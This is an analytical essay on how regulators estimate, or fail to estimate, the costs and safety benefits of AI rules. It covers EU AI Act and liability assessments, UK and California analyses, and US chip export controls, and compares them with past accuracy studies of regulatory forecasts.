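The Board discussed the first draft of the AI Act's assessment on 16 December 2020 and gave it a negative opinion. According to the European Commission's record, the Board found three significant shortcomings. The draft did not make clear how the Act would fit with other AI initiatives, particularly on liability. It also included too little about the content of the options and did not show how large the costs would be for the systems that the Act would regulate.

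The lack of any estimate of safety benefits was not one of the three. The Board came closest to the subject in its more detailed requests, where it told the officials to "make clear what success would look like" and specify indicators, and asked how they could reliably identify high risks in systems that are complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. The published assessment describes success and lists indicators, so the officials met the first request without making a forecast.

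The officials submitted a second draft on 23 February 2021, and the Board approved it in March. The Board's one remaining criticism was that the officials had not clearly justified their cost figures or given their sources. It wanted them to explain where and why the figures differed from those in the supporting study. The Board did no more than note the table of benefits.

The Board thus demanded evidence for a figure of €6,000–7,000 per system but accepted "not quantifiable". Five years later, it rejected a draft on cloud computing partly because the benefit-cost ratios were implausible. Each decision is easy to defend, but together they give officials a reason to leave benefits unquantified, because a weak estimate can get a draft rejected when leaving it out might not.

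### The AI Liability Directive

Officials did offer a number for the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022 to help people harmed by AI win compensation. Victims often have to prove that someone's wrongful act caused the damage, which is hard if only the developer knows how the system works. The directive would have helped victims get information about some AI systems and let courts presume that a company had caused the damage if it had broken relevant rules of the AI Act.

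The draft assessment predicted that the directive would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market. According to the European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2022), officials estimated how much of the 2025 market would be affected by legal uncertainty about liability, and took 5% of that. They must therefore have valued the affected part at about €10–22 billion.

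The 5% came from an economic study of six uses of AI: self-driving vehicles, delivery robots and drones, traffic management, warehouse robots, medical diagnosis, and robotic lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners. The study predicted that new liability rules would raise the production value of the affected cross-border trade by 5–7%. However, it had modelled a policy that combined easier proof with strict liability (a duty to pay even without fault) for a few uses, and the Commission left strict liability out of its proposal. Officials allowed for this by choosing the bottom of the range, and applied the 5% to every affected sector.

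All of that money would go to businesses active in AI. For victims, the officials estimated only a saving of about €2,000 per case in legal and technical costs. They gave no figure for how much more compensation victims would receive, because most of the products were not yet on the market and there were no statistics on the damage they caused. They also listed "Safer AI systems" as an indirect benefit, since a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it, but they left the amount blank.

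On the cost side of the same summary, the officials came close to estimating the additional compensation. They expected liability insurance premiums in the EU to rise by €5.35–16.1 million a year, because companies would have to pay for damage that victims would otherwise bear themselves. This increase is a very rough guide to what victims would gain, since premiums also cover insurers' costs and the officials simply assumed that the part of the premiums due to AI would rise by 15%. Still, it suggests that victims would gain only 1–1.5% as much as businesses were forecast to gain.

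In April 2022 the Board gave a positive opinion with reservations. It objected that the study had not modelled the options in the draft, and that businesses seemed to doubt they would benefit. It also wanted a baseline that better accounted for the AI Act, which should reduce the damage AI causes and so the need for compensation. To quantify that baseline, the officials would have had to estimate how much harm the AI Act would prevent, which the Commission had called impossible a year earlier.

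The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the directive because it saw no prospect of an agreement, so nobody will be able to check the forecast. The withdrawal also weakens the AI Act's assessment, because the Commission had argued in 2021 that liability rules would give companies an additional incentive to comply with the Act, and that only the two together could fully provide legal certainty and a single market for trustworthy AI. The EU's revised law on defective products covers software, but it does not replace everything in the directive.

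### British estimates of trust and discrimination

The British government, unlike the Commission, quantified trust. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) compares three options with doing nothing. Existing regulators could follow a set of AI principles voluntarily. They could instead have a legal duty to consider those principles, with support from a central team. The government preferred this second option. The third was to create a new AI regulator and copy most of the EU's AI Act.

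Experts estimated that the preferred option would raise public trust in AI by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The department then calculated the extra profit for AI companies in 2023:

0.05 points × 40% (the share of perceived risk that regulation affects) × 0.12 (the effect of perceived risk on the intention to buy) × £11.2 billion in revenue × 10% profit margin = £2.7 million

Together with a much smaller gain from data sharing, this came to £35.9 million over ten years. The department gave its lowest confidence rating to both the 0.05 and the 0.12, which came from a study of online shopping. If the true change in trust were 0.5 points, the benefit would be ten times as large.

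The department did not put a money value on reduced harm. It rated the reduction "low" for the voluntary principles, "medium" for its preferred option and "high" for the copy of the AI Act. The totals therefore include all the costs it could price but almost none of the safety benefits. They show a net loss of £351 million for the preferred option and £7.5 billion for the copy of the AI Act, so on those totals alone, the government should have done nothing.

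The department did give one example of how a safety benefit might be estimated. A 2018 study had put the cost of workplace discrimination in the UK at £127 billion. If AI caused 1% of that discrimination, and regulation made a discriminatory outcome 10% less likely, the benefit would be £127 million, which the department rounded to "roughly £100m". It left this figure out of its totals. It couldn't say what period the £127 billion covered, because the study was no longer available online.

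The result depends on whether the £127 billion is a yearly cost. If it is, the benefit over ten years would be about £1 billion after discounting at the department's 3.5% a year, and the preferred option's benefits would exceed its costs. If the £127 million is a one-off gain, the option's costs would still exceed its benefits.

A break-even calculation is a better use of the same weak data. Suppose the £127 billion is yearly and AI causes 1% of it, or £1.27 billion. The preferred option would then pay for itself if it prevented about 3% of that discrimination, while the copy of the AI Act would need to prevent about 71%. If AI causes only 0.1%, the thresholds rise to about 33% and more than 700%, so the copy of the AI Act could not pay for itself by reducing workplace discrimination alone. Benefits from preventing other harms would lower all these thresholds.

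Ministers would have seen from these percentages, which are not forecasts, that the answer depended heavily on how much discrimination AI causes, which researchers could investigate.

### California's privacy rules

California's privacy agency adopted rules that require many businesses to assess the risks of how they use personal data, audit their cybersecurity, and meet new duties when they use automated technology to make decisions about people. Only some of these requirements concern AI. According to Goodwin's *California’s New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary, the agency removed the words "artificial intelligence" from the text before its board approved it in July 2025, though the rules still affect AI. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the think tank FPF (2025).

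Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), economists from a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, prepared the forecast in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*. Besides compliance costs, they predicted how the rules would change jobs and tax revenue across California for about a decade.

According to the summary by the California Department of Finance (2024), which comments on such assessments, employment would be up to 126,000 jobs lower in 2030 and 241,000 higher in 2036. State tax revenue would be $2.7 billion lower in the first year and $6.1 billion higher by 2036.

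An evaluator could hardly test these forecasts, although they pass much of the five-part test. They have an outcome, a size and a date, and official statistics track both jobs and tax revenue. But California has roughly 18 million jobs, so a loss of 126,000 is about 0.7%, and a mild recession could easily hide it. To detect the loss, the evaluator would have to know quite precisely how many jobs the state would have had without the rules.

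The Department of Finance generally agreed with the method but wanted the assessment to clearly identify its baseline for state revenue. The economists put the largest fall in revenue at about $3 billion, or 0.13%. But $3 billion is 0.13% of $2.3 trillion, which is many times what California collects in taxes in a year. Either the percentage or the baseline must refer to something else, and a reader can't tell which.

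The monetary benefit the economists estimated was avoided losses from cybercrime. Cybersecurity audits could plausibly reduce those losses by finding weaknesses before criminals do. Rules about automated decisions would do little to prevent cybercrime, so the AI provisions account for little or none of the claimed benefit. Even if the rules raised employment in 2036 by exactly 241,000, that would not show that automated decisions had become fairer.

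The California Privacy Protection Agency says privacy benefits are challenging to measure, and it made much of its case for them qualitatively. It proposed the rules in late 2024 with an October version of the assessment and took comments until February 2025. SIFMA (2025), an association of securities firms, asked for a more rigorous comparison of costs and benefits. It also wanted some of the duties to apply only at 500,000 or more consumers, or 250,000 or more if the data were sensitive.

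A higher threshold would have cut costs. To judge its effect on protection, the agency would have needed to know how much of the harm comes from businesses below the threshold. It could have estimated that share with a forecast for the AI provisions alone, but not with a forecast of state-wide employment.

### The case for leaving safety out of the numbers

Officials have several good arguments for describing safety benefits only in words. One is that harm is usually priced from what people pay to reduce small risks, and this method doesn't work for rights. The California Privacy Protection Agency points out that cognitive biases can make consumers poor judges of risk. If people give away their data without understanding what could happen to it, the price they accept is a poor measure of the harm.

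Data are also scarce. The officials who worked on the AI Liability Directive could not have counted injuries from products that nobody had yet sold. Precise numbers can also mislead. The figure of £35.9 million for trust in Britain looks exact, but it depends on two inputs in which the department had the least confidence. Readers who see only the summary may well mistake it for a measurement.

Estimating some harms may also distract lawmakers from others. If officials estimated injuries but not discrimination, for example, lawmakers might pay attention only to injuries. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that regulation based on anticipating risks can hide the harms that are hardest to quantify and leave out risks to marginalised groups. The paper's own study of reports by 18 US state committees on AI found that the committees stressed AI's benefits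 more than its risks, which they discussed only briefly.

### The case for a rough number

The same worry is also a reason to attempt an estimate, because the costs will have numbers either way, and benefits without numbers are easy to leave out of the calculation. The Commission rejected rules for all AI without weighing the additional safety against the billions they would cost. In 2025 it did much the same with the delay of the high-risk rules, counting the savings but not the lost protection.

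An assessment can give a break-even figure even when data is lacking. The Commission estimated that the AI Act's high-risk rules would cost €200–600 million a year. If each incident did €1 million of harm, the rules would have to prevent 200 to 600 incidents a year to break even.

Officials can do the same for discrimination, because courts already put a monetary value on it. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology cites the scale that British courts and tribunals use for injury to feelings, which runs from £900 for a minor episode to £42,900 for a very serious one, on top of any lost earnings. If an average case were worth €10,000, and the Act had no other benefit, it would have to prevent 20,000 to 60,000 cases a year. That is a lot of cases, though one widely used recruitment system could unfairly reject thousands of people. Lawmakers could debate whether the figure was realistic,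 which they can't do when the benefit is described only as "not quantifiable".

False precision is the strongest objection, and it applies much more to prices than to counts. An official can forecast that a rule will prevent between 50 and 500 injuries without being falsely precise. A range that wide may not settle whether the rule is worthwhile, but an evaluator who found that the rule had prevented only five injuries could say the forecast had failed.

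The Commission could have split the first row of its benefit table into safety and rights. For safety, it could have given a range for injuries from AI in machinery, where accident registers already exist. For rights, it could have left out the monetary value and paid for a survey of discrimination by automated systems before the law applied, as it had already paid for a survey of AI uptake.

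## Export controls on AI chips

Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to limit what China's military can do with them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes these rules, tightened them in October 2023 and relaxed them in January 2026. Both times it forecast how many licence applications the change would cause, but not how much the change would slow or speed up Chinese AI.

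### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and some of the equipment for making them, to China. It normally refuses such licences, a policy it calls a presumption of denial. The rule set limits on a chip's computing power and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, slowed the data exchange on two of its models and went on selling them to China as the A800 and H800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the limits to cover those models, and required licences for exports to many more countries and to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are.

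The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before it left office. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy almost none. Each remaining country could import the equivalent of about 50,000 high-end chips, or twice that if its government reached an agreement with the United States, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

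The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed that announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). It found that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, so the rule was still legally in effect.

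Policy on sales to China changed direction several times in 2025. In April the administration stopped exports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2023 limits, and in July it promised to allow them again. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Under the rule, BIS considers applications to export the H200 and similar chips case by case. The exporter has to certify that the sales will not delay chips for US customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples. Sales of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its sales to US customers.

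In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) explains that a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one abroad. BIS now treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a news report on work by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that exporters now also need a licence to sell advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees an increased risk that buyers will pass them on.

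### What BIS estimated

The official notice of a US rule has a part called "Rulemaking Requirements", in which the agency lists the procedural laws that apply and estimates the paperwork. The table shows these estimates for four BIS rules. The November 2025 rule suspended controls on companies owned by foreign firms on a US trade blacklist.

| Rule | BIS's estimate |
|---|---|
| October 2022: first chip controls | 1,700 more licence applications a year |
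| October 2023: tighter limits | 200 licence applications and 3,000 notifications a year; 950 extra hours for the notifications |
| November 2025: one-year suspension of controls on blacklisted firms' affiliates | 245 fewer applications |
| January 2026: case-by-case review of the H200 | 100 more applications a year; 28.3 extra hours |

BIS forecast that the rule would add 1,700 applications a year. This is a proper causal forecast, since it predicts the rule's effect over a set period and BIS itself counts the applications. A year later, BIS wrote that it had received fewer than it forecast, though it did not give the number. It left the total unchanged because it decided that the 200 applications expected under the new rule would fit within the old estimate.

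Even an accurate count of licence applications would be weak evidence of the controls' effect. Companies may have sent few because they expected a refusal and gave up the sale, which would mean the rule worked as BIS wanted. They may also have sent few because their customers had switched to the H800, which didn't need a licence, and that would mean companies had found a way round the rule.

BIS's estimates of total hours don't match its own figures for the time each submission takes. In 2023 it put that time at 29.4 minutes, so 3,000 notifications would take 1,470 hours, not the estimated 950. In 2026 it gave 29.7 minutes, so 100 applications would take 49.5 hours, not 28.3. The estimates cover only the forms, not the work of choosing a laboratory or screening a customer's users. At $200 an hour, 28.3 hours cost $5,660, much less than the price of one H200.

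Neither notice includes a dollar estimate of lost or additional sales. Agencies normally have to analyse a rule in detail if its yearly economic effect reaches $100 million. At roughly $30,000 a chip, sales of about 3,300 H200s would reach that amount.

### Which exemptions BIS used

BIS did not consult the public before adopting either rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual requirements for advance notice, comments and a delay before a rule takes effect. In 2023 BIS also relied on an exemption for military and foreign affairs. Because BIS did not have to consult the public, it did not have to analyse the effects on small firms.

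Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to weigh costs and benefits, and its exemption for military and foreign affairs doesn't cover exports of non-defence goods. BIS acknowledged that both rules were "significant" under the order. Its 2023 notice repeated the instruction to assess costs and benefits, but then discussed paperwork without giving an assessment.

In January 2026 BIS claimed a further exemption, from President Trump's order that agencies identify ten rules to repeal for every new one. It said the main direct benefit of allowing H200 sales to China was "to improve national security", the same reason it had given for restricting chips in 2023. Both decisions could be right, because the technology and the market had changed, but BIS did not estimate the benefit either time, so nobody can compare the two estimates.

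The 2018 law does require some evaluation. The government must weigh the effects on the American economy before it uses export controls, and a yearly report to Congress must cover their effect on American scientific and technological leadership. One commenter on the 2022 rule asked BIS to collect evidence from industry for this report, and BIS agreed to invite comments. These provisions mainly concern harm to the United States, so the report could cover what the controls cost American companies without assessing whether the controls slowed down anyone in China.

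### The forecast implied by the aims

According to the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS wanted to restrict China's ability to buy and make high-end chips for military use. In 2023 it explained that AI models trained on advanced chips could improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Its reasoning implies a causal chain:

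1. Chinese organisations get fewer advanced chips than they would without the controls.
2. They therefore have less computing power.
3. Their AI models are weaker, or reach a given level later.
4. China's armed forces and security services gain less from AI.

The controls can lose some of their effect at each step. Smugglers can bring in chips, Chinese factories can replace some of the missing computing power, and developers can learn to train models with less. China's armed forces may also not need the best models.

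Officials could have put numbers on the first three steps, as an invented example shows. Suppose Chinese developers' computing power would triple every year without the controls, and the controls always remove 40% of it. The developers would then reach any given amount of computing power about five and a half months late, because growing from 60% to 100% of it takes log(1/0.6) ÷ log 3 = 0.46 of a year. If Chinese-made chips replaced a quarter of the lost computing power, the loss would be 30% and the delay just under four months. If developers also saved two months by copying American models, the delay would fall to about two months.

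| Computing power removed | Delay |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 months |
| 30% | 3.9 months |
| 40% | 5.6 months |
| 80% | 17.6 months |

The delay grows much faster than the loss of computing power. Controls that stop four fifths of the computing power cause about seven times as much delay as controls that stop one fifth, so a forecast depends heavily on how well officials expect to enforce them.

The fourth step is the hardest to quantify. One commenter told BIS that China's military systems mostly use older chips made in China, and that China could probably develop advanced ones if it needed them, though more slowly and at great cost. BIS replied that some weapons might not need the most advanced chips, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used to design weapons did. The commenter and BIS agreed that there would be a delay but disagreed about its military value, and neither estimated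 how many months it would last.

BIS's stated aims name a broad outcome, China's ability to modernise its military, but have none of the other four parts of the five-part test. The same is true of the November 2026 rule as CyberScoop quotes it. BIS expects the restrictions to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI on American chips. That claim would be true even if those companies trained only one model fewer.

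### Forecasts by supporters and opponents

People outside BIS were more willing to make predictions. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that AI smarter than almost all humans would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. This forecast has a date and a rough threshold, and it makes the success of the controls depend on how many chips reach China, which someone could try to count.

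In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS, told Congress that he expected Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to be able to make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. His forecast assumed the controls were in place, so even if it proved accurate, it would not show how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls.

Opponents mostly predicted that the controls would hurt American companies and help Chinese ones. Oracle's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) warned that the AI Diffusion rule would shrink the market for American cloud and chip companies and probably push much of the world towards Chinese technology. Oracle sells cloud computing, so it had a commercial interest in the rule, and its forecast could not be tested because the government never enforced the rule. Among the comments on the 2022 rule, one predicted that China would flood the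 world with cheap older chips, and another reported that the controls had already significantly helped Chinese suppliers of materials. BIS accepted that both kinds of side effect were possible.

In 2020 the Boston Consulting Group predicted that American chip companies, which then had about 48% of the world market, would lose eight percentage points within three to five years if the restrictions of that time stayed in place, and 18 points if the United States banned all sales to China. The government kept those restrictions and added much stricter ones, yet by 2024 the American share was about 50%, largely because of demand for AI chips. The share did not fall as predicted, but the forecast may still have been right about the effect of the restrictions, since American companies might have had 55% without them.

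Nvidia made a narrower prediction in May 2025, when it told investors that the block on the H20 would cost it about $8 billion in sales the next quarter. It did lose its Chinese H20 sales that quarter, but the $8 billion figure depends on Nvidia's own estimate of what it would have sold.

A survey by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, supports the opponents' view that licensing costs American companies business. *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* found that more than half of the responding technology exporters said they had lost business or contracts because of delays, and a similar share said they had lost customers to foreign competitors. Companies with bad experiences are more likely to answer such a survey, and it covers technology exports in general, not just AI chips. It also measures the effect of delays, which BIS could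 shorten without changing any control.

### Smuggled and rented chips

SemiAnalysis estimates that enough restricted Nvidia chips have reached China to use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity, AIAIAI.FYI reports. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 1.5 gigawatts is enough for about 750,000 to one million chips. That is a very large leak, but it is below the "millions" in Amodei's forecast. Chinese companies could add rented and domestically made chips to that total.

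Investigators are still examining Megaspeed, a company with Chinese links. It reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China, according to CyberScoop. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of an investigation in Singapore.

In October 2023, BIS asked the public what to do about cloud customers who train large models on rented chips they could not import, but it did not restrict this access until its November 2026 rule. In the rule's first weeks, SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled. This early figure for the rule's cost combines cancelled contracts with delayed ones, which may go ahead once the company has a licence. It also doesn't measure lost computing power in China, because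 SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to move some of their training home and continue to run finished models abroad.

Licensing decisions can matter as much as the text of a rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. In January, BIS had forecast the number of applications but not the number of chips it would approve. A forecast of approved chips would have been far more useful, because a single application can cover thousands of them.

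### Chips made in China

Kessler's forecast for Huawei seems to have been too low. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best AI chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 for 2025.

But the result depends on what counts as made in China. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than two million dies (the pieces of silicon inside a chip) that ended up with Huawei, according to a March 2025 CSIS analysis by Gregory Allen. Huawei had used other companies to hide that it was the customer. Its best chip contains two dies, so that was enough for about a million chips. An evaluator who counted finished chips would credit Chinese factories with dies made in Taiwan, and might conclude that the controls on chip-making equipment had failed when the failure was in checking TSMC's customers.

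### Copying models

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. This saves computing power, because the stronger model's developer has already done much of the work. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through fraudulent accounts.

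If distillation is as useful as these companies believe, the third step of the causal chain is weaker than BIS assumed in 2022. Chinese models could stay close to American ones even if the controls cut computing power as planned. But Chinese developers would still need chips to run their models for millions of users, and they could not overtake the best existing model by copying it.

### The gap between Chinese and American models

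The most common evidence in this debate is how far the best Chinese models are behind the best American ones, which depends on the measure. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* reports that, on a website where people compare the answers of two unnamed models, the best American model was 9.3% ahead of the best Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7% ahead in February 2025. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. People who chat with two models may not notice differences that appear in difficult mathematics or programming, so the gap can nearly close on the first measure and remain large on the second.

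The size of the gap between American and Chinese AI doesn't show whether the controls worked, though critics treat a small gap as proof of failure and supporters treat any gap as proof of success. The effect depends on what the gap would have been without the controls, which nobody can observe. Suppose the gap is seven months. If it would have been two months without the controls, they delayed China by five. If it would have been seven anyway, because American companies had more money and experience, they achieved nothing. And if the controls pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient, the gap might have been nine months without them, so they did harm.

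There is also hardly any record of the gap before the controls, so a comparison of the trend before and after them would have almost no earlier data to use. BIS adopted the controls in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when most of the tests now used to rank the models did not exist.

The controls have also changed too often for one before-and-after comparison to work. DeepSeek trained the model that made it famous in January 2025 on 2,048 H800 chips, a type that Nvidia could legally sell to China until BIS closed the gap in October 2023. Its success is better evidence about the 2022 limits, which left a nearly equivalent chip on the market, than about the stricter ones that followed, though critics took it as evidence that chip controls don't work. An evaluator would also have to separate the months when Nvidia could sell the H20 freely, the period when it was banned,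 and the period after sales were allowed again.

Stockpiling also makes it harder to tell when export controls take effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips because they feared tighter rules. A company with a two-year stock may show no effect for two years, and its purchases inflate chip sales in the years before the rule.

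### A study that identifies an effect

Economists have identified one effect of US export controls, their effect on American suppliers. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, studies suppliers whose Chinese customers became subject to export controls. It compares their share price movements with those predicted from the rest of the market, and their later development with that of similar firms whose customers were not affected. The similar firms provide a baseline, which BIS's notices lack.

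The suppliers lost a total of $130 billion in market value. Their profits, employment and bank loans fell, and they were more likely to drop Chinese customers, including some the controls did not cover. The paper found no evidence that the suppliers replaced these customers with others in the United States or allied countries.

This is much stronger evidence than a survey, although the study covers export controls in general, and a fall in share prices reflects what investors expect. The study can't show whether the controls work, because it measures their cost to American companies. The same method is hard to use for Chinese AI because the chip controls apply to all of China at once, whereas only some of the many American suppliers were affected.

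GAO has also reviewed the 2022 and 2023 rules. Its *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* and the report's summary say that BIS worked with six other agencies on the rules and asked companies for feedback to make them clearer. These are outputs, which a rule can have without delaying any Chinese AI models.

### Secrecy and speed

BIS has a good reason not to announce some controls in advance. It told commenters in 2023 that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Chinese companies' orders that summer suggest that this fear was realistic. Publishing a forecast could also help companies get around a control. For example, a forecast that a rule would cut Huawei's output by 60% because it lacked one machine would show Huawei which machine to get. Some of the evidence behind a forecast may also come from spies, and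 the law generally stops BIS from releasing companies' licensing data.

These are reasons to delay publishing a forecast, but officials could still make one. BIS had to choose limits for computing power and data exchange, so its staff must have had some idea of what different limits would do. They could write that down in a classified file on the day they adopt the rule, and the government could publish it three or four years later, when the chips in question are obsolete. Until then, auditors with security clearance could check it. The European Commission has given itself up to three months after its most urgent proposals to publish the analysis behind them. BIS may already have secret forecasts like these. If it does, publishing the one from October 2022 would now reveal little that China could use.

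The need for speed also varies by rule. Buyers don't stockpile chips because a rule is about to be relaxed, and the president had announced the H200 decision five weeks before BIS adopted it in January 2026. The need for secrecy or speed therefore doesn't explain the missing forecast for that decision. BIS had publicly asked for advice on remote access three years before it acted.

A sealed forecast for that rule could have been one sentence: "In December 2028, Chinese developers will have between 15% and 35% less computing power than they would have had without this rule, according to the intelligence agencies' yearly estimate." It has an outcome, a baseline, a range, a date and a source of data. Officials would still have to estimate the baseline again in 2028, and they might disagree about it. But they would be checking a number from 2026 that nobody could have adjusted to fit the result.

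## How impact forecasts have held up in other fields

Nobody can yet check the main forecasts about AI rules, but for some decades-old rules in other fields, researchers have compared the official forecast with what happened. Most of these rules are American and deal with pollution, workplace accidents, cars or household appliances.

### How rarely anyone looks back

Federal agencies published 113,798 final rules between 1981 and 2004, according to OMB's *2005 Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations* (2005). For 190 of the rules that OMB reviewed, agencies expected costs or benefits of more than $100 million a year for companies or for state and local governments. As far as OMB knew, most of those 190 had never been studied to see whether they worked as intended. OMB staff then searched for every federal rule that had both a published forecast and a later study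 of its results. They found 47, all issued between 1975 and 1996.

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, point out that agencies have neither a legal mandate nor a bureaucratic incentive to check their own forecasts. Such checks take up staff time, and the results can be embarrassing.

The European Commission asks more of its officials, who are supposed to evaluate an existing law before they propose changing it. Many EU laws also set a date for a review. The European Court of Auditors examined this system in 2018 and judged it well established but incomplete. The OECD has repeatedly found in its surveys that member governments do much more analysis before adopting a rule than after. In the AI Omnibus, the Commission proposed changing the AI Act's high-risk rules before there was anything to evaluate.

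### Forecasts against results

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson worked at Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) paid for part of their study. They asked more than 50 experts to suggest rules that had both an official cost forecast and a reasonably detailed later estimate, usually by an independent researcher. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later estimate fell within the agency's range or, where the agency gave a single number, within 25% of that number. Their working paper covers 25 rules, and the published version, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28.

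OMB used the same 25% limit for its 47 rules and applied it to benefits as well as costs. It mostly compared physical benefits, such as lives saved or tons of pollution prevented.

*Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarizes a newer set of comparisons, nine case studies that Resources for the Future commissioned from its own staff and from universities. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports a tally for the project's 22 forecasts of benefits.

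| Forecast | Review | Number compared | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11, including unclear cases | 3 |
| Cost per unit of pollution or risk removed | 1999 | 25 | 12 | 7 | 6 |
| Cost | 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Benefits | 2005 | 39 | 19 | 18 | 2 |
| Benefits, without pesticide bans | 2005 | 26 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| Benefits | 2018 project | 22 | 10 | 6 | 6 |

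Twelve of the 18 accurate benefit forecasts in the 2005 review were for EPA pesticide bans. Farmers stop using a pesticide once it is banned, so a forecast that a ban will reduce its use is accurate almost by definition. Among the other rules, agencies overestimated the benefits about two-thirds of the time.

The evidence on costs is more mixed. Four of the 16 overestimates in the 2005 review come from energy standards for air conditioners and washing machines, whose prices fell faster than the Department of Energy had expected. Without those four, agencies overestimated costs as often as they underestimated them.

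OMB concluded that agencies tend to overestimate both costs and benefits, but benefits more, and that this pattern fits the theory that organisations produce information favourable to their own actions. The Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, had objected that the draft was misleading because considerable evidence shows that agencies routinely overestimate costs. OMB replied that the group's material mostly summarised studies OMB had already counted, or dealt with forecasts by industry.

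The disagreement matters most for the ratio of benefits to costs. An agency that overestimates both by the same proportion still gets the ratio right. OMB found that agencies had overestimated the ratio for 22 of the 47 rules and underestimated it for 14. The Resources for the Future team had found no such tendency, and OMB attributed the difference largely to nine rules whose forecasts came from outside US federal agencies. Seven of those nine rules turned out better than expected.

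Harrington (2006), in *Grading Estimates of the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulation*, reviewed the comparison and found it problematic, though slightly less so than a widely quoted estimate that federal regulation costs $1 trillion a year. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, has summarised the paper's count of 61 rules. The benefit-cost ratio was about right for 16 of them, better than forecast for 24 and worse for 21. With samples this small, including or excluding nine rules can reverse the answer, so neither claim about the ratio is reliable. The finding that agencies seldom underestimate benefits is better supported, though the five appliance standards in the 2018 project are an exception.

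A forecast can also fail the 25% test and still lead to the right decision. NHTSA overestimated how many lives airbags would save by a factor of three or more, but a later analysis using the corrected figure still found airbags a relatively good investment.

### Why costs come out too high

A rule can cost less than forecast because complying was cheaper than expected or because fewer firms complied. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters, $20 million in total, and to remove 7,500 tons of pollution. If a new filter halves the price, the factories remove the same 7,500 tons for $10 million. If half of the factories ignore the rule, total spending is also $10 million, but the rest remove only 3,750 tons. An evaluator who looked only at total spending would report the same savings in both cases.

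Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of total cost were too high far more often than too low. But the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) overestimated the cost per unit about as often as they underestimated it. The remaining overestimates of total cost came from agencies expecting their rules to achieve more than they did.

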